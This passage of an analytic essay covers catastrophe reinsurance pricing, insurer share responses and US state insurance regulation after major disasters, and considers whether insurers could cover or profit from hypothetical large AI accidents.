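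The later fall in prices is better evidence that lost capital had pushed them up. Prices began to fall after 1994, even though the Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles that January and was one of the costliest disasters in American history. If prices had risen only because reinsurers learned that natural disasters were a greater risk than they had thought, Northridge should have confirmed this and kept prices high. A fall is what we would expect if reinsurers had been short of capital and were now rebuilding it.

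In a later paper, *On the Pricing of Intermediated Risks*, Froot and O'Connell found that prices exceed fair value most after large events. They concluded that reinsurers' high cost of capital is an important reason, and that market power does not fully explain the gap. Browne, Hoyt and Marais (2022) reached a similar view of the wider American property and liability market, using quarterly data from 1980 to 2021. They found that shifts in supply explain the underwriting cycle well, and that the cycle also moves with inflation and the returns investors can earn elsewhere. Reinsurers can therefore run short of capital even without a disaster.

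### The record from Andrew to Ian

Catastrophes cost American insurers $38.6 billion between 1992 and 1994, in 1994 dollars, more than the $34.6 billion they had cost in the previous 43 years. Hurricane Andrew accounted for about $20 billion of that total. Reinsurance prices more than doubled over the three years, then began to decline. In 1993, the price per dollar of expected loss was between five and seven times its historical average, according to *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance*. That average was low because reinsurers had charged less than the expected loss in some years of the late 1970s and early 1980s.

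Some insurers could not get the cover they wanted at any price. National Underwriter's *Property Cat Woes Have Financial Solutions* (1997) reports that the average American catastrophe programme had shrunk 35% by January 1993, from about $144.3 million to $93.7 million.

A year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Cummins and Lewis estimated the insured losses at $40 to $70 billion. Commercial insurance prices were already rising before the attacks and rose further afterwards. But most reinsurers refused to cover terrorism instead of charging more for it.

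The shortage after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 is harder to explain by lost capital alone. In July 2006, PropertyCasualty360's *Industry loss warranties bolster cat reinsurance* called the lack of American catastrophe cover unprecedented and forecast that it would worsen in 2007, although investors had already put in significant new money. If cover is still short after capital returns, either customers want more cover or reinsurers consider each contract riskier. Both may well have been true after Katrina, which cost about $60 billion.

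Hurricane Ian struck Florida in September 2022, when reinsurance prices were already rising. Insurance Insider's *Guy Carpenter property cat RoL index up 15% at mid-year* reports that American rates on line had risen by about 15% by the middle of that year, the largest increase since 2006. Reinsurers had also already lost capital that year because rising interest rates cut the value of their bonds. At the January 2023 renewals, they sharply raised prices and attachment points.

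Artemis' *Guy Carpenter Global Property Catastrophe Rate-On-Line Index* shows that property catastrophe reinsurance prices peaked in 2024. Its comparisons imply that worldwide prices were then about 70% above their 2017 low. U.S. prices had roughly doubled, according to Artemis' *Guy Carpenter U.S. Property Catastrophe Rate-On-Line Index*. Both indices track the premium per dollar of coverage limit, so part of the rise may reflect greater risk.

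### Why the Los Angeles fires did not stop prices falling

Guy Carpenter's global index of property catastrophe reinsurance prices fell by about 8% in 2025 and by another 12% in January 2026. After the mid-year renewals, its fall for 2026 had reached 16%, which Artemis calls the steepest annual fall since the late 1990s. The index was then 23% below its 2024 peak but still almost 32% above its 2017 low. Other brokers' indexes fell by similar amounts in January, Gallagher Re's by 15% and Howden Re's by 14.7% (Dyson, 2026).

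The fires that burned parts of Los Angeles in January 2025 were the costliest insured disaster of that year. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in March that the credit-rating agency Moody's expected the fires and two hurricanes from the previous autumn would probably steady American prices by the middle of the year. Instead, prices kept falling at about the same pace, and then faster. Moody's later concluded that the fires had not significantly supported prices, according to Reinsurance News.

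Reinsurers paid about 20% of the world's insured catastrophe losses before 2023, but have paid only about 12% since they raised their attachment points, an executive at Guy Carpenter told Dyson. Guy Carpenter estimates 2025 insured catastrophe losses at $121 billion, according to Carrier Management. Reinsurers would have paid about $14.5 billion of that at 12%, compared with about $24 billion at the old share.

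The higher attachment points were probably not essential, however. *Capital inflows drive rate pullback at January 2026 renewals* (Bolivar) cites Howden's estimate that reinsurers' capital was about $501 billion at the end of 2025. Howden's total is well below Aon's, but the growth rate matters more here. Capital grew by 8%, or $37 billion, in a year that included the fires. If reinsurers had paid another $10 billion in claims, their capital would still have grown by about $27 billion, and they would still have been competing to use it.

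Most of that money came from their own profits. Their return on equity, the yearly profit as a share of the owners' capital, was 21.9% in 2023, 16.4% in 2024 and an expected 17.6% in 2025, according to Carrier Management. That is nearly nine percentage points a year more than their investors required. Insurance Business' *Reinsurers enter 2027 renewals with record capital* (2026) reports 19.9% for the first half of 2026.

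After Hurricane Andrew, even insurers with no hurricane risk paid more for reinsurance, because reinsurers everywhere were short of capital. By contrast, in mid-2026 prices fell by up to 5% even for American insurers that had suffered catastrophe losses, and by up to 25% for those without losses, according to figures from the rating agency Fitch in *Property cat reinsurance rates set to soften further in 2027* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026). The deepest cuts came in the remote layers, which had the highest prices relative to expected loss in Froot's data from the 1990s. However, Artemis notes that some American programmes with losses had paid more in January 2026.

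Most forecasts are for prices to fall further in January 2027. Moody's surveyed 40 insurers that buy reinsurance, and more of them expected lower property prices than in its survey a year earlier (Garlick, *Reinsurance renewals set to soften further, Moody's warns*). The most likely fall was 7.5% to 15%, according to the headline of Evans (2026), *Property reinsurance prices most likely to fall 7.5% to 15% in 2027*. By November, expected cuts were at least 10% (Green, 2026, *Reinsurers face 10%+ cuts on Jan. 1*). Fitch's forecast was conditional on no very large loss occurring in the second half of 2026. In October, Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, raised its profit forecast to €6.6 billion because catastrophe losses were low (Rosanes, 2026, *Low catastrophe losses drive Munich Re guidance raise ahead of soft renewal*).

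*Reinsurance buyers expect further property rate declines* (Musselwhite, 2026) reports that about a quarter of the insurers in the Moody's survey also expect attachment points to fall. If attachment points fall, reinsurers will again pay for more of the medium-sized disasters, and at lower prices. Howden's head of industry analysis told Dyson that reinsurers still earned slightly more than their cost of capital in January, but that prices were not far from their floor.

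### Who keeps the extra premium

Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion a year in premiums and then loses $2 billion in a disaster. Prices are 40% above their old level in the first year afterwards, 25% in the second and 10% in the third, and then return to normal. If the insurer sells the same amount of cover throughout, it collects an extra $750 million over the three years. It is still $1.25 billion worse off than if the disaster had never happened.

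A new company that sells the same amount of cover over those three years collects the same extra $750 million and has no earlier loss to recover. An existing insurer that had lost $750 million, or three-quarters of a year's premium, would break even, and one that had lost less would gain from the disaster.

The result depends on the size of the price rise. If prices doubled for three years, as they roughly did after Hurricane Andrew, the insurer would collect an extra $3 billion and finish $1 billion ahead, provided its customers kept buying. But the disaster may leave it with too little capital to sell as much as before. If it can support only three-quarters of its old business, the extra $750 million falls to about $560 million, and it also loses its ordinary profit on the customers it turns away.

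Insurers gain only from the part of a price rise that comes from scarce capital or stronger demand. Suppose the insurer had expected claims of $500 million a year, and the disaster convinces everyone that the true figure is $600 million. Then $300 million of the extra premium covers the higher expected claims. The new company keeps $450 million, and the old one is down $1.55 billion.

The reinsurers that started in Bermuda after major disasters are the best-known real example. RenaissanceRe opened there in 1993, when prices were at their peak, and had no claims to pay from Hurricane Andrew. AXIS and Lancashire followed within months of the September 2001 attacks and Hurricane Katrina, respectively. All three are among the 20 reinsurers in the rating agency S&P's benchmark group (Bender 2026, *Viewpoint*). That group leaves out start-ups that failed or were sold, so it can't be used to judge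 how well such companies do on average.

A new reinsurer's advantage is temporary. Its capital helps bring prices down, and once it has sold cover, it can lose money in the next disaster like any other insurer.

After 2022, existing reinsurers kept much of the gain. Their losses on bonds were partly temporary, because most of the bonds would still pay out in full if held to maturity. They also collected higher premiums while paying a smaller share of losses, because attachment points had risen. They could hardly have done this if rivals with fresh capital had been ready to offer cover on the old terms.

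### What happened to insurers' shares

If investors had foreseen every figure in the example above, the insurer's market value would have fallen by $1.25 billion on the day of the disaster, which is the $2 billion loss minus the value of the future gain. Shares in an insurer with no losses from the disaster would have risen. Economists look for such effects with event studies, which estimate how a share usually moves with the whole market and treat any departure from that pattern in the days after an event as an "abnormal" return caused by the event.

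Shelor, Anderson and Cross (1992), in *Gaining from loss*, found that insurers' shares rose after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in the San Francisco area. The usual explanation is that investors expected frightened Californians to buy more insurance. Local property companies had no such offsetting gain, and their shares fell, according to a review by Koerniadi, Krishnamurti and Tourani-Rad (2011).

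The average includes companies that fared differently. As the worked example predicts, insurers with a lot of business in the stricken area often lost value after Loma Prieta and Andrew, while less exposed insurers in the same region gained, according to earlier studies reported by Cummins and Lewis. Cagle (1996) found that Hurricane Hugo in 1989 also hurt the shares of the more exposed insurers.

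Lamb (1995) found that property insurers' shares fell on the day Hurricane Andrew struck the coast. Cummins and Lewis repeated the study, allowing for the higher volatility of share prices after a shock, which makes a chance fall easier to mistake for a real one. They still found a fall, but the statistical evidence for it was weaker. They could not reproduce Lamb's finding that shares of the most exposed insurers fell furthest.

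Japanese insurers did not see the kind of gain that followed the Loma Prieta earthquake in 1989. *Market reactions to the 1995 Hanshin-Awaji earthquake* found that the disaster, which devastated Kobe, significantly reduced the value of Japanese insurers, especially those that had sold more earthquake cover in the damaged area. The Northridge earthquake had also hurt American insurers' shares a year earlier, so the 1989 rise looks more like an exception than the rule, even for earthquakes. Investors have difficulty partly because nobody knows the size of the insured losses at first. *Insurer stock price responses to the disclosure of revised insured loss estimates* (2000) follows changes to the estimates for Northridge over 18 months.

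Cummins and Lewis also studied 43 American insurers, each worth more than $500 million, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Relative to the market, their shares lost about 4% on the first day and about 5% over the first week. They then regained about 3% over the next 25 days. (The paper dates the first loss to 11 September, but American stock exchanges stayed closed until the 17th, so it must belong to another trading day.)

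Strong and weak insurers fared alike in the first week. After that, those with one of the two highest financial ratings, A++ or A+, recovered, while those rated A or A− kept losing value. Unrated insurers, mostly offshore reinsurers, also recovered. Business customers want an insurer that will still be solvent when they claim, so they tend to move to the strongest companies after a shock. Ratings made no visible difference after Andrew or Northridge. Cummins and Lewis suggest that households, which bore much of the damage in those disasters, pay less attention to ratings.

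Higher expected prices are only one possible reason insurers' shares recovered in 2001. Investors may also have been relieved that no second attack came, or may have expected insurers to exclude terrorism or the government to take over the risk. But the news about losses was not improving. Morgan Stanley published a loss estimate of $30 to $70 billion on a day when insurers' shares rose significantly.

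Quiet years can be bad for reinsurers' shares for the same reason. The four largest European reinsurers lost market value from December 2025, and Dyson notes that the decline accelerated once the price cuts at the January 2026 renewals became clear. Analysts had barely lowered their profit forecasts for 2026, so shareholders were presumably worried about later years.

### What an insurer would need to gain from an AI catastrophe

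To profit from a disaster, an insurer must survive it with enough capital to sell new cover, and it must be free to raise its prices. It must also still be willing to insure the risk, and its customers must still have the money to pay. An AI catastrophe could leave any of these conditions unmet.

Even if reinsurers paid for all $20 billion of damage from the faulty update, they would lose 2.5% of the $800 billion they hold, and the industry would easily survive. Judging by the Los Angeles fires, such a loss probably wouldn't even raise the price of hurricane cover. The claims would probably fall on the few companies that specialise in cyber and technology risks, and some of these might end up like the insurer that lost $2 billion on $1 billion of premium.

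An insurer's survival can also depend on other companies paying what they owe it. The American insurer Reliance failed in 2001, and Cummins and Lewis report that slow payment by its reinsurers after the September 11 attacks hastened its collapse. An AI failure that affected many insurers at once could cause similar delays, especially if the companies disagreed about which policies covered it.

If an engineered pandemic cost $1.6 trillion, the insurers that survived would mostly be those that had excluded the loss or had little exposure to it. They would have few competitors, but their investments would have fallen in value. A collapse in AI companies' share prices would also reduce the value of insurers' investments, but it would produce few claims, so customers would be less frightened and have less reason to pay more for cover.

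Insurers can raise prices after a disaster because their contracts last one year, if regulators allow it. This works best when everyone learns of the loss at once, as with a hurricane. If a flaw in an AI model corrupted companies' accounts for three years before anyone noticed, the insurer would have sold three years of cover at the old price. It could charge more from the fourth year on, but it would have to recoup three years of claims instead of one.

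**Insurers must still be willing to cover the risk**, which is perhaps the hardest condition to meet. After Hurricane Andrew, modelling firms could improve their estimates using what was already known about wind and buildings. Terrorism depends on people's intentions and on government policy, much of it secret, and reinsurers left that market. Deliberate misuse of AI has the same problem. AI accidents may be easier to cover, because engineers can sometimes find the defect and remove it.

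An insurer would gain most from an accident whose cause engineers soon fix but customers continue to fear, because prices would then rise more than the risk. If the accident instead showed that nobody could reliably control AI agents, insurers might be unwilling to sell cover at any price.

Data centres are already a small example of insurance being scarce despite plentiful capital. Moody's estimates that companies will invest about $3 trillion in them over roughly five years, mostly for AI. Some still struggle to find insurance. A Moody's executive quoted by Garlick says insurers are cautious because so much value is concentrated in one place, not because they lack money. Another asked whether the owner of a $20 billion site needs to insure all of it.

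There would probably still be customers who can pay after the $20 billion accident. Musselwhite reports that most insurers in the Moody's survey do not expect the growing use of AI to change how much cyber reinsurance they buy in 2027. A serious accident could therefore increase demand substantially. Moody's itself expects AI to matter more to this market eventually.

Larger losses would hurt customers as well as insurers, and extinction would leave no customers. After a pandemic that cost trillions, many businesses would be bankrupt or waiting for government aid. If AI pushed down the wages of millions of people, they would have less to spend on insurance, whatever they thought of the risk.

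A reinsurer is most likely to profit from an AI catastrophe if the damage costs tens of billions of dollars, engineers understand the cause, and the losses fall on other companies' policyholders. Reinsurers that have not covered AI risk could gain, and so could new ones founded afterwards. Someone who buys shares in today's reinsurers as a hedge against AI gets no stake in those new companies, and the reinsurers they own may have to pay some of the claims.

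## How regulation changes after a disaster

After a disaster, an insurer may need a regulator's permission to raise its prices. In the United States, a 1945 federal law leaves insurance regulation to the states, whose rate rules apply to the policies that households and businesses buy but not to private reinsurance. Reinsurers could therefore double their prices after Hurricane Andrew, while home insurers needed permission to pass the increase on to their customers.

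### What regulators control

An insurer's home state supervises its solvency, checking that it has enough capital to pay its claims. Each state where it sells policies can regulate its rates, its policy wording, and its freedom to cancel policies or leave the market.

Nearly every state requires that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, according to the Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force's *U.S. Homeowners Insurance Rate Regulation* (2026), a draft paper by state regulators. Some states must approve a new rate before it takes effect, while others let insurers start charging it during the review.

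After a disaster, insurers usually want higher rates, narrower policies and fewer customers in the affected area, and regulators come under pressure to refuse. Solvency rules tend to tighten because some insurers have just failed. But a state with too few willing insurers may also accept financially weak ones.

Rates are supposed to cover future losses, so an insurer can't charge customers for the disaster it has just paid for. The insurer in the last section collected an extra $750 million in the three years after a disaster, of which $300 million covered higher expected claims. If the regulator had allowed only that $300 million, the insurer would have rebuilt none of its capital. To collect more, it would have had to persuade the regulator that its capital or reinsurance now cost more.

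Voters have good reason to want the regulator to refuse premium increases. They notice a higher premium immediately, but they find out that an insurer is weak only when the next disaster comes. Even then, a state guaranty fund pays most of a failed insurer's claims and passes the cost on to other insurers and their customers.

### Florida after Hurricane Andrew

Claims from Hurricane Andrew in 1992 equalled about ten years of Florida's property insurance premiums, according to the Florida House of Representatives (1997). Ten insurers failed, according to the Florida Senate's *Whether Florida's Insurance Laws are Adequate* (2000). The state's guaranty association had $50 million in cash and could levy another $63 million from surviving insurers that year, but it was still about $500 million short. In December, the legislature authorised bonds to fill the gap. Insurers repaid the bonds through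 an extra levy of up to 2% of premiums, which they could pass on to policyholders. Floridians whose homes were not hit by Andrew were still paying the levy in early 1997.

Before Hurricane Andrew, a Florida insurer could refuse to renew as many policies as it liked. In May 1993, the legislature banned insurers for 180 days from dropping home policies to reduce their hurricane risk. From November, they could drop up to 5% of their policies a year statewide and 10% in any one county, with exceptions for companies whose solvency was at risk. At that pace, an insurer would have needed more than ten years to halve its Florida business through non-renewals alone. The legislature extended the limits twice, keeping them in force until June 2001.

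Insurers cut their risk in other ways. They became stricter about new customers, as an article from FORC describes, and raised deductibles. State Farm and Allstate each set up a separate Florida company so that the next hurricane would not threaten the rest of the group. State Farm had paid $3.6 billion in Hurricane Andrew claims and had needed money from its parent to stay solvent.

Florida also created an insurer of last resort for homeowners whom private companies would not cover. By 1997, this insurer and an older one for windstorms covered more than 900,000 properties, including almost 15% of the state's residential properties and more than 30% of those in Dade County, where Andrew had struck. If they ran short of money, they could charge private insurers a levy. Florida Trend pointed out in the mid-1990s that this gave private companies a strong incentive to leave faster once the limits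 on non-renewal ended.

*Insurance Guaranty Funds* (Abramson, Sastry and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect from levies to cover failed insurers. Healthy insurers sell less in states where others have failed, partly to limit their share of the levies. These levies therefore help pay for one disaster but can reduce private cover for the next.

Florida paid private companies to take over policies from its insurer of last resort, which it wanted to shrink. Thirty-four companies had taken more than 927,000 policies by 2000. That year, the rating agency A.M. Best warned that several of these companies might not survive a single catastrophe, though it later conceded that it might have overstated the danger. The worry was reasonable, given research described by Columbia Business School, with data up to 2018, on insurers that the rating firm Demotech had graded A. Many operated in only one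 state, and 19% of them went bankrupt.

Florida's two insurers of last resort merged in 2002 to form the state-backed Citizens Property Insurance Corporation. Citizens (2026) had at least $9.6 billion available to pay claims for the 2026 hurricane season, and credited its strong position to recent reforms and fewer policies. In *Under the Weather*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2015) found that the wealthiest homeowners received the largest subsidies from Citizens, because expensive houses tend to be near the sea.

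In November 1993, the state also created a reinsurer, the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, which still operates. Nearly all home insurers in the state must buy its cover, and they choose whether it will pay 45%, 75% or 90% of their hurricane losses above an attachment point. The fund pays at most $17 billion a season across all insurers. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, it charges less than private reinsurers because it pays no federal tax and adds no charge for profit or risk. Without the $13.5 million charge for capital, the $300 million layer in the earlier example would cost $16.5 million instead of $30 million.

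The fund can leave out the charge because Florida's insurance customers bear the risk that investors would otherwise bear. It had $9.66 billion at the end of 2025, so it would have to borrow about $7.3 billion if a season used up the full $17 billion. It would repay the debt through a levy of up to 6% a year on most property and casualty premiums in the state, including car insurance. On premiums of $92 billion, that could raise about $5.5 billion a year. Florida drivers who rent their homes are therefore in effect helping to reinsure beach houses, without receiving the 4 to 6% extra return that a reinsurer's shareholders would want.

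### California after the Northridge earthquake

California had required home insurers to offer earthquake cover since 1985, so a company that wanted to avoid earthquake risk had to stop selling home insurance. The Northridge earthquake of January 1994 cost insurers around $15 billion, several times the earthquake premiums they had collected in the state over the previous 25 years. Within a year, companies with more than 90% of the home insurance market had restricted or stopped sales of new home policies.

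After insurers pulled back from California and Florida, members of the U.S. House of Representatives heard at a hearing that some homeowners had very little chance of finding cover. California responded to the pullback by letting insurers offer less coverage. In 1995, it allowed a basic earthquake policy with a 15% deductible, so the owner of a $400,000 house would pay for the first $60,000 of damage. The California Earthquake Authority, a publicly run insurer with privately supplied capital, opened in December 1996. Home insurers that joined could meet their legal duty by offering its policies instead of their own. The authority bought cover from Warren Buffett's company.

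The home insurance market recovered, but many Californians went without earthquake cover. About a third of insured homes had it in the mid-1990s, compared with little more than a tenth in recent years. If an earthquake uses up the authority's money, it can pay each policyholder only a share of what they are owed, and the state does not have to make up the rest.

### California around the Los Angeles fires

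Californians voted in 1988 to make the insurance commissioner an elected official who must approve rates in advance. An insurer that asks for a rate increase of more than 7% can face a public hearing, which works as a price cap, according to an article from Columbia Business School. For years, the state also barred insurers from using catastrophe models to set overall wildfire rates and from charging customers for the cost of reinsurance. State Farm, the state's largest home insurer, stopped taking new customers in May 2023 and announced in March 2024 that it would drop about 72,000 policies.

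California was already changing its home insurance rules when the fires struck in January 2025. United Policyholders' *Inside California's Home Insurance Squeeze* describes the changes, called the Sustainable Insurance Strategy. Insurers may now use catastrophe models to set premiums, and include reinsurance costs in them, if they sell more policies in fire-prone areas. A large insurer generally has to reach 85% of its statewide market share in those areas, so one with 10% of the state's market would need 8.5% there.

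After the fires, an existing law stopped insurers from dropping customers in and around the burned areas for a year. The FAIR Plan, California's insurer of last resort, ran short of money and levied $1 billion on private insurers, according to California Globe's *Why California's Home Insurance Market Collapsed* (2025), a critique of the state's regulation. An insurer with a fifth of the market would owe about $200 million, even if none of its customers' houses had burned. Under rules from 2024, insurers could ask to recover half the levy from policyholders.

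State Farm's Californian subsidiary asked for an emergency rate rise of 22% in February 2025. The commissioner at first refused and asked for more evidence, then approved 17% from June. In return, the parent company lent the subsidiary $400 million, and the subsidiary agreed to pause most non-renewals. Customers and the parent thus shared the cost of rebuilding the subsidiary's capital.

The FAIR Plan's rates rose by an average of 29.1% in mid-October 2026, according to CBS News' *California FAIR Plan rates jump nearly 30%* (2026). The Stanford Woods Institute's *California's home insurance crisis is spreading beyond wildfire country* reports that average home premiums rose 84% between the end of 2020 and March 2026. It also describes growing reliance on the FAIR Plan in places with moderate or low wildfire risk, so the shortage of private cover has spread beyond the houses most likely to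 burn.

The dispute over rates continued in late 2026. In October, the state introduced a new process for reviewing rates. *Insurance Commissioner Silences Public Input on Rising Insurance Rates* (Balber, 2026) says the process will shut out the public. Balber works for Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that regularly challenges insurers' rate requests. Jane Kim, who led the primary for insurance commissioner, campaigned for a state-run disaster pool. *Jane Kim's plan to remake California insurance draws fire* (Sellers, 2026) reports that her opponent and several people in the industry said the plan was not financially viable.

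### Do rate limits shift costs to other states?

*Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* (Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva, 2022) tested whether insurers make up for low rates in strict states by charging more elsewhere. It used home insurers' requests for rate changes from 2009 to 2019 and compared the rise each insurer said it needed with the rise it received. For example, an insurer that said it needed 10% and received 5% got half. The paper classed states with a larger average gap as stricter and sorted the states into three equal groups.

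They then followed the same insurer across different states. Where regulation was light, insurers raised rates after losses in other states as well as local ones. A large rise in out-of-state losses added 0.94% a year to rates, more than a quarter of the usual yearly increase of 3.3%. Out-of-state losses had this effect only when they came from strict or moderately strict states. For example, a disaster in California would raise rates in Virginia, where regulation is light, but a disaster in Virginia would not raise rates in California or New Hampshire.

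This pattern is hard to explain if insurers are only learning about risk, because an insurer should learn at least as much about New Hampshire's risks from a hurricane in Virginia as from a wildfire in California. The pattern makes sense if the insurer needs to rebuild its capital and raises prices wherever regulators let it.

The researchers also compared 514 postal areas along 11 borders between a strict state and a lightly regulated one, where houses on both sides face nearly the same weather. They tracked the price of the same policy, $350,000 of cover on a 30-year-old house. After a disaster that hit both sides, prices rose 4 to 6% more on the lightly regulated side. After a disaster in a distant strict state, prices also rose 3 to 6% more on the lightly regulated side, but only at insurers that did a substantial part of their business in that distant state.

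The extra cost to any one household is modest. The researchers project that customers in lightly regulated states will pay an extra $8 billion over ten years, about $2.4 billion of it because of losses in stricter states. That $2.4 billion averages $240 million a year, compared with the roughly $120 billion that homeowners nationwide spend on premiums annually.

State regulators reject the finding. The Task Force argues that insurers must justify their rates with evidence from the state concerned, and that a rise in reinsurance or building costs after a distant disaster is not a subsidy. It cites a review of insurers' rate requests in Iowa before and after a 2017 hailstorm in Minnesota, and in Virginia before and after hurricanes and wildfires elsewhere. None of the requests included losses from other states, and the reviewers saw no suspicious changes in method.

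Both findings could be true, because insurers often ask for lower rates than their calculations would justify. Suppose an insurer can justify a 6% rise in Virginia but normally asks for 3% to keep its customers. After a bad year in California, it asks for 4%. Nothing about California appears in the paperwork, and the rate is still legal, but Virginians pay more because of a Californian loss. The reviewers also treated as routine a change in one insurer's profit allowance from 6% to 7%, which is about the size of the effect the economists measured.

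The evidence on whether strict rules drive insurers out has changed. In 2022, Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva found that exits were rare, especially among large companies. The abstract of the later version, *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* in the *Journal of Finance*, reports that the gap between rates and risk increases exits from highly regulated states. An insurer may tolerate low rates for years if it expects to recover the money elsewhere or hopes that the rules will change, so a study that ends in 2019 could easily miss the consequences.

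### The case for controlling rates

Homeowners with a mortgage have to buy insurance, and most can't easily compare policies. Their position is especially weak after a disaster, when few insurers want new customers. Without rate review, an insurer could charge far more than it needs to cover its risks and rebuild its capital. Reinsurers' profits after 2022, well above what their investors required, show that prices can rise more than necessary.

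Some of the best evidence for rate control comes from the study that critics of regulation cite. Oh and colleagues found that rates in lightly regulated states had risen faster than expected losses, which suggests that profit margins were growing. Customers on the strict side of the 11 borders paid 14% less. Some of that saving may be a subsidy from other states, and some may be profit that regulators refused to allow.

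Balber of Consumer Watchdog claims that California's new review rules would have blocked $2.6 billion in past savings on car, home and liability insurance. Her group has a stake in the old system, so the figure calls for some caution, but even a fraction of it would be a lot of money for customers. InsuranceNewsNet reports in *Despite rate hikes, study finds California home insurance costs are middle-of-the-pack* that the poorest quarter of Californian homeowners spend about 3% of their income on home insurance, compared with 1% for homeowners in general. If their premiums doubled, some would have to drop their cover. Weill and Gourevitch warn in *Prospects and Challenges of Risk-Based Insurance Pricing for Disaster Adaptation* that prices that closely follow risk can cause this kind of harm, though they also have benefits.

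Rate review can also stop insurers from charging too little. An insurer that wins customers with unrealistically low prices may fail in the next disaster and leave its rivals to pay its claims. Problems arise when regulators enforce the ban on excessive rates but neglect the ban on inadequate ones. A limit on profit margins can last for decades, but insurers will eventually leave the market if rates stay below expected losses.

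### Changing the cover after the event

A state can also try to make insurers pay for losses that their policies exclude. When governments closed businesses in March 2020, many owners claimed on their business interruption insurance, which replaces income lost when a business cannot operate. Most of these policies paid only if there was physical damage, and many had excluded viruses since 2006, after the SARS outbreak. Lawmakers in New Jersey, Ohio, Massachusetts, New York and several other states proposed bills to make insurers pay anyway. The New Jersey bill covered businesses with fewer than 100 employees and would have spread the cost among insurers through a levy.

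The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, an industry group, estimated that small businesses were losing $255 to $431 billion a month. About $800 billion of capital backed all American home, car and business insurance, so paying those losses in full would have used it up in two to three months. The group had an interest in a large estimate, and policy limits would have reduced the payments, but even paying a quarter of the lower figure each month would have exhausted the capital in about a year.

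None of the bills became law. Part of the opposition was constitutional. The US Constitution restricts laws that impair existing contracts and requires compensation when the government takes private property, though neither protection is absolute. In 1998, a federal appeals court ruled on the insurer Vesta's challenge to Florida's limits on non-renewal. The court agreed that the law substantially impaired insurers' contracts, but rejected that objection because the law served a legitimate public purpose. It sent back to a lower court the question of whether Florida had taken Vesta's property, and the two sides settled. The pandemic bills went further than Florida's law, which made insurers keep selling cover for a known risk in return for a premium. The bills would have made insurers pay for a risk that nobody had paid them to take.

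An insurer of a new technology has to allow for such laws even if they rarely pass. Suppose it sells ordinary business policies that exclude damage by AI agents, and a severe AI accident would cost it $2 billion if the exclusion did not hold. It puts the yearly chance of the accident at 1% and the chance that lawmakers or courts would then override the exclusion at 10%. The expected loss is $2 million a year. But to be able to pay, the insurer needs $2 billion in capital. If investors require 5 percentage points more than ordinary returns on that capital, it costs another $100 million a year.

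The 1-in-200-year standard would not require the insurer to hold that capital, because the combined chance is only 1 in 1,000. An insurer that ignores the danger can therefore charge less than one that prepares for it. The 10% estimate may also be too low for the largest accidents, because political pressure grows with the number of uninsured victims. If the insurer's reinsurance treaty still excludes AI, the insurer may have to pay the claims itself.

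A cap on the total payout is safer for the insurer than an exclusion. The New Jersey bill would have overridden virus exclusions but kept each policy's limit. An insurer worried about a similar law for AI can therefore sell policies with lower limits. It can also lobby for clear rules before a disaster. The Florida Senate report notes that insurers might prefer to know in advance what restrictions a state will impose after a hurricane, and that a law imposing them is easier to defend in court if it predates the policies it affects.

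### What would carry over to an AI disaster

Insurers would almost certainly face similar pressure to pay after an AI disaster. If the faulty update caused $20 billion in damage to several thousand businesses, many owners would discover that their policies excluded AI, and they would have the same complaint as restaurant owners in 2020. Lawmakers might find it easier to make insurers pay this time, because the bill would be far smaller than the pandemic's $255 billion a month.

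States could also ban AI exclusions in new policies, or require insurers to offer AI cover. Congress did something similar for terrorism in 2002, with federal money behind it. The Northridge case suggests that compulsory cover could backfire without such help. If every liability insurer had to cover AI, an insurer that feared an AI catastrophe could avoid the risk only by no longer selling liability insurance, and a hospital or builder might lose cover that had nothing to do with AI. California ended its crisis after Northridge by allowing a policy that covered much less and moving the earthquake risk to a separate insurer.

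**Rate caps and bans on non-renewal** depend more on the politics of home insurance. Millions of voters own homes, their lenders require them to buy insurance, and they cannot move their houses to another state. Frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are few and rich, and a politician would win few votes by keeping their premiums low. States also tend to regulate prices lightly for large commercial policies. An insurer with capital left after an AI accident would therefore be freer to raise prices than a Californian home insurer was after the fires.

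That could change if small businesses or doctors could not work without AI cover. Many states set up insurers of last resort for doctors during the malpractice insurance crisis of the 1970s. The Florida body that stepped in to cover homeowners after Hurricane Andrew had also originally served businesses (PropertyCasualty360, *Former Florida Insurance Commissioner Recalls Hurricane Andrew's Game-Changing Impact*, 2012).

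But state-level schemes would have trouble with a large AI loss. Florida could spread the cost of Hurricane Andrew over drivers and homeowners the storm had missed, and national insurers could raise money from customers in other states, but a faulty AI model could hit customers in every state on the same day. Florida's hurricane levy, at its maximum of about $5.5 billion a year, would take almost four years to raise $20 billion.

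## When a technological risk can be insured

Insurers who had already agreed to cover a large AI accident would pay its victims sooner than a levy that takes almost four years to collect. But insurers will agree to cover such an accident only if they can estimate the risk, survive the worst outcome and charge a price that customers will pay.

### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982, Baruch Berliner set out nine criteria for judging whether a risk is insurable. Researchers still use them; for example, the Geneva Association (2014), an insurance industry think tank, applied them to cyber risk.

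| Criterion | What an insurer needs to know |
|---|---|
| Randomness | Do losses happen by chance, and independently of each other? |
| Maximum possible loss | Could the insurer survive the worst case? |
| Average loss | Is a typical claim of a manageable size? |
| Loss frequency | Do losses happen often enough to estimate their rate? |
| Information asymmetry | Do customers know much more about their own risk than the insurer does? |
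| Premium | Will customers pay enough to cover both claims and capital? |
| Coverage limits | Is the most the insurer will pay enough to be useful? |
| Public policy | Would the cover encourage harm or offend social values? |
| Legal permissibility | Does the law allow the cover, and is it clear who is liable? |

The law may forbid a kind of cover, but the other criteria are mostly matters of degree, and an insurer can often make up for a weakness in one by adjusting another. It can charge more if it doubts its estimate of the risk, or lower the limit on what it will pay if the worst case is too large. With a $10 million limit, the insurer pays at most $10 million towards a $500 million lawsuit, and the customer has to find the other $490 million. In practice, a risk is insurable when the most that buyers would pay for a useful amount of cover exceeds the least that insurers would accept.

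Insurers sell cover for cyber risk although it meets the criteria poorly. American cyber premiums were about $1.3 billion a year when the Geneva Association wrote. Worldwide premiums have since reached $16 billion, according to Trout and colleagues, but insurance still pays for only 1 to 10% of the economy's cyber losses.

### What a shared fault does to the price

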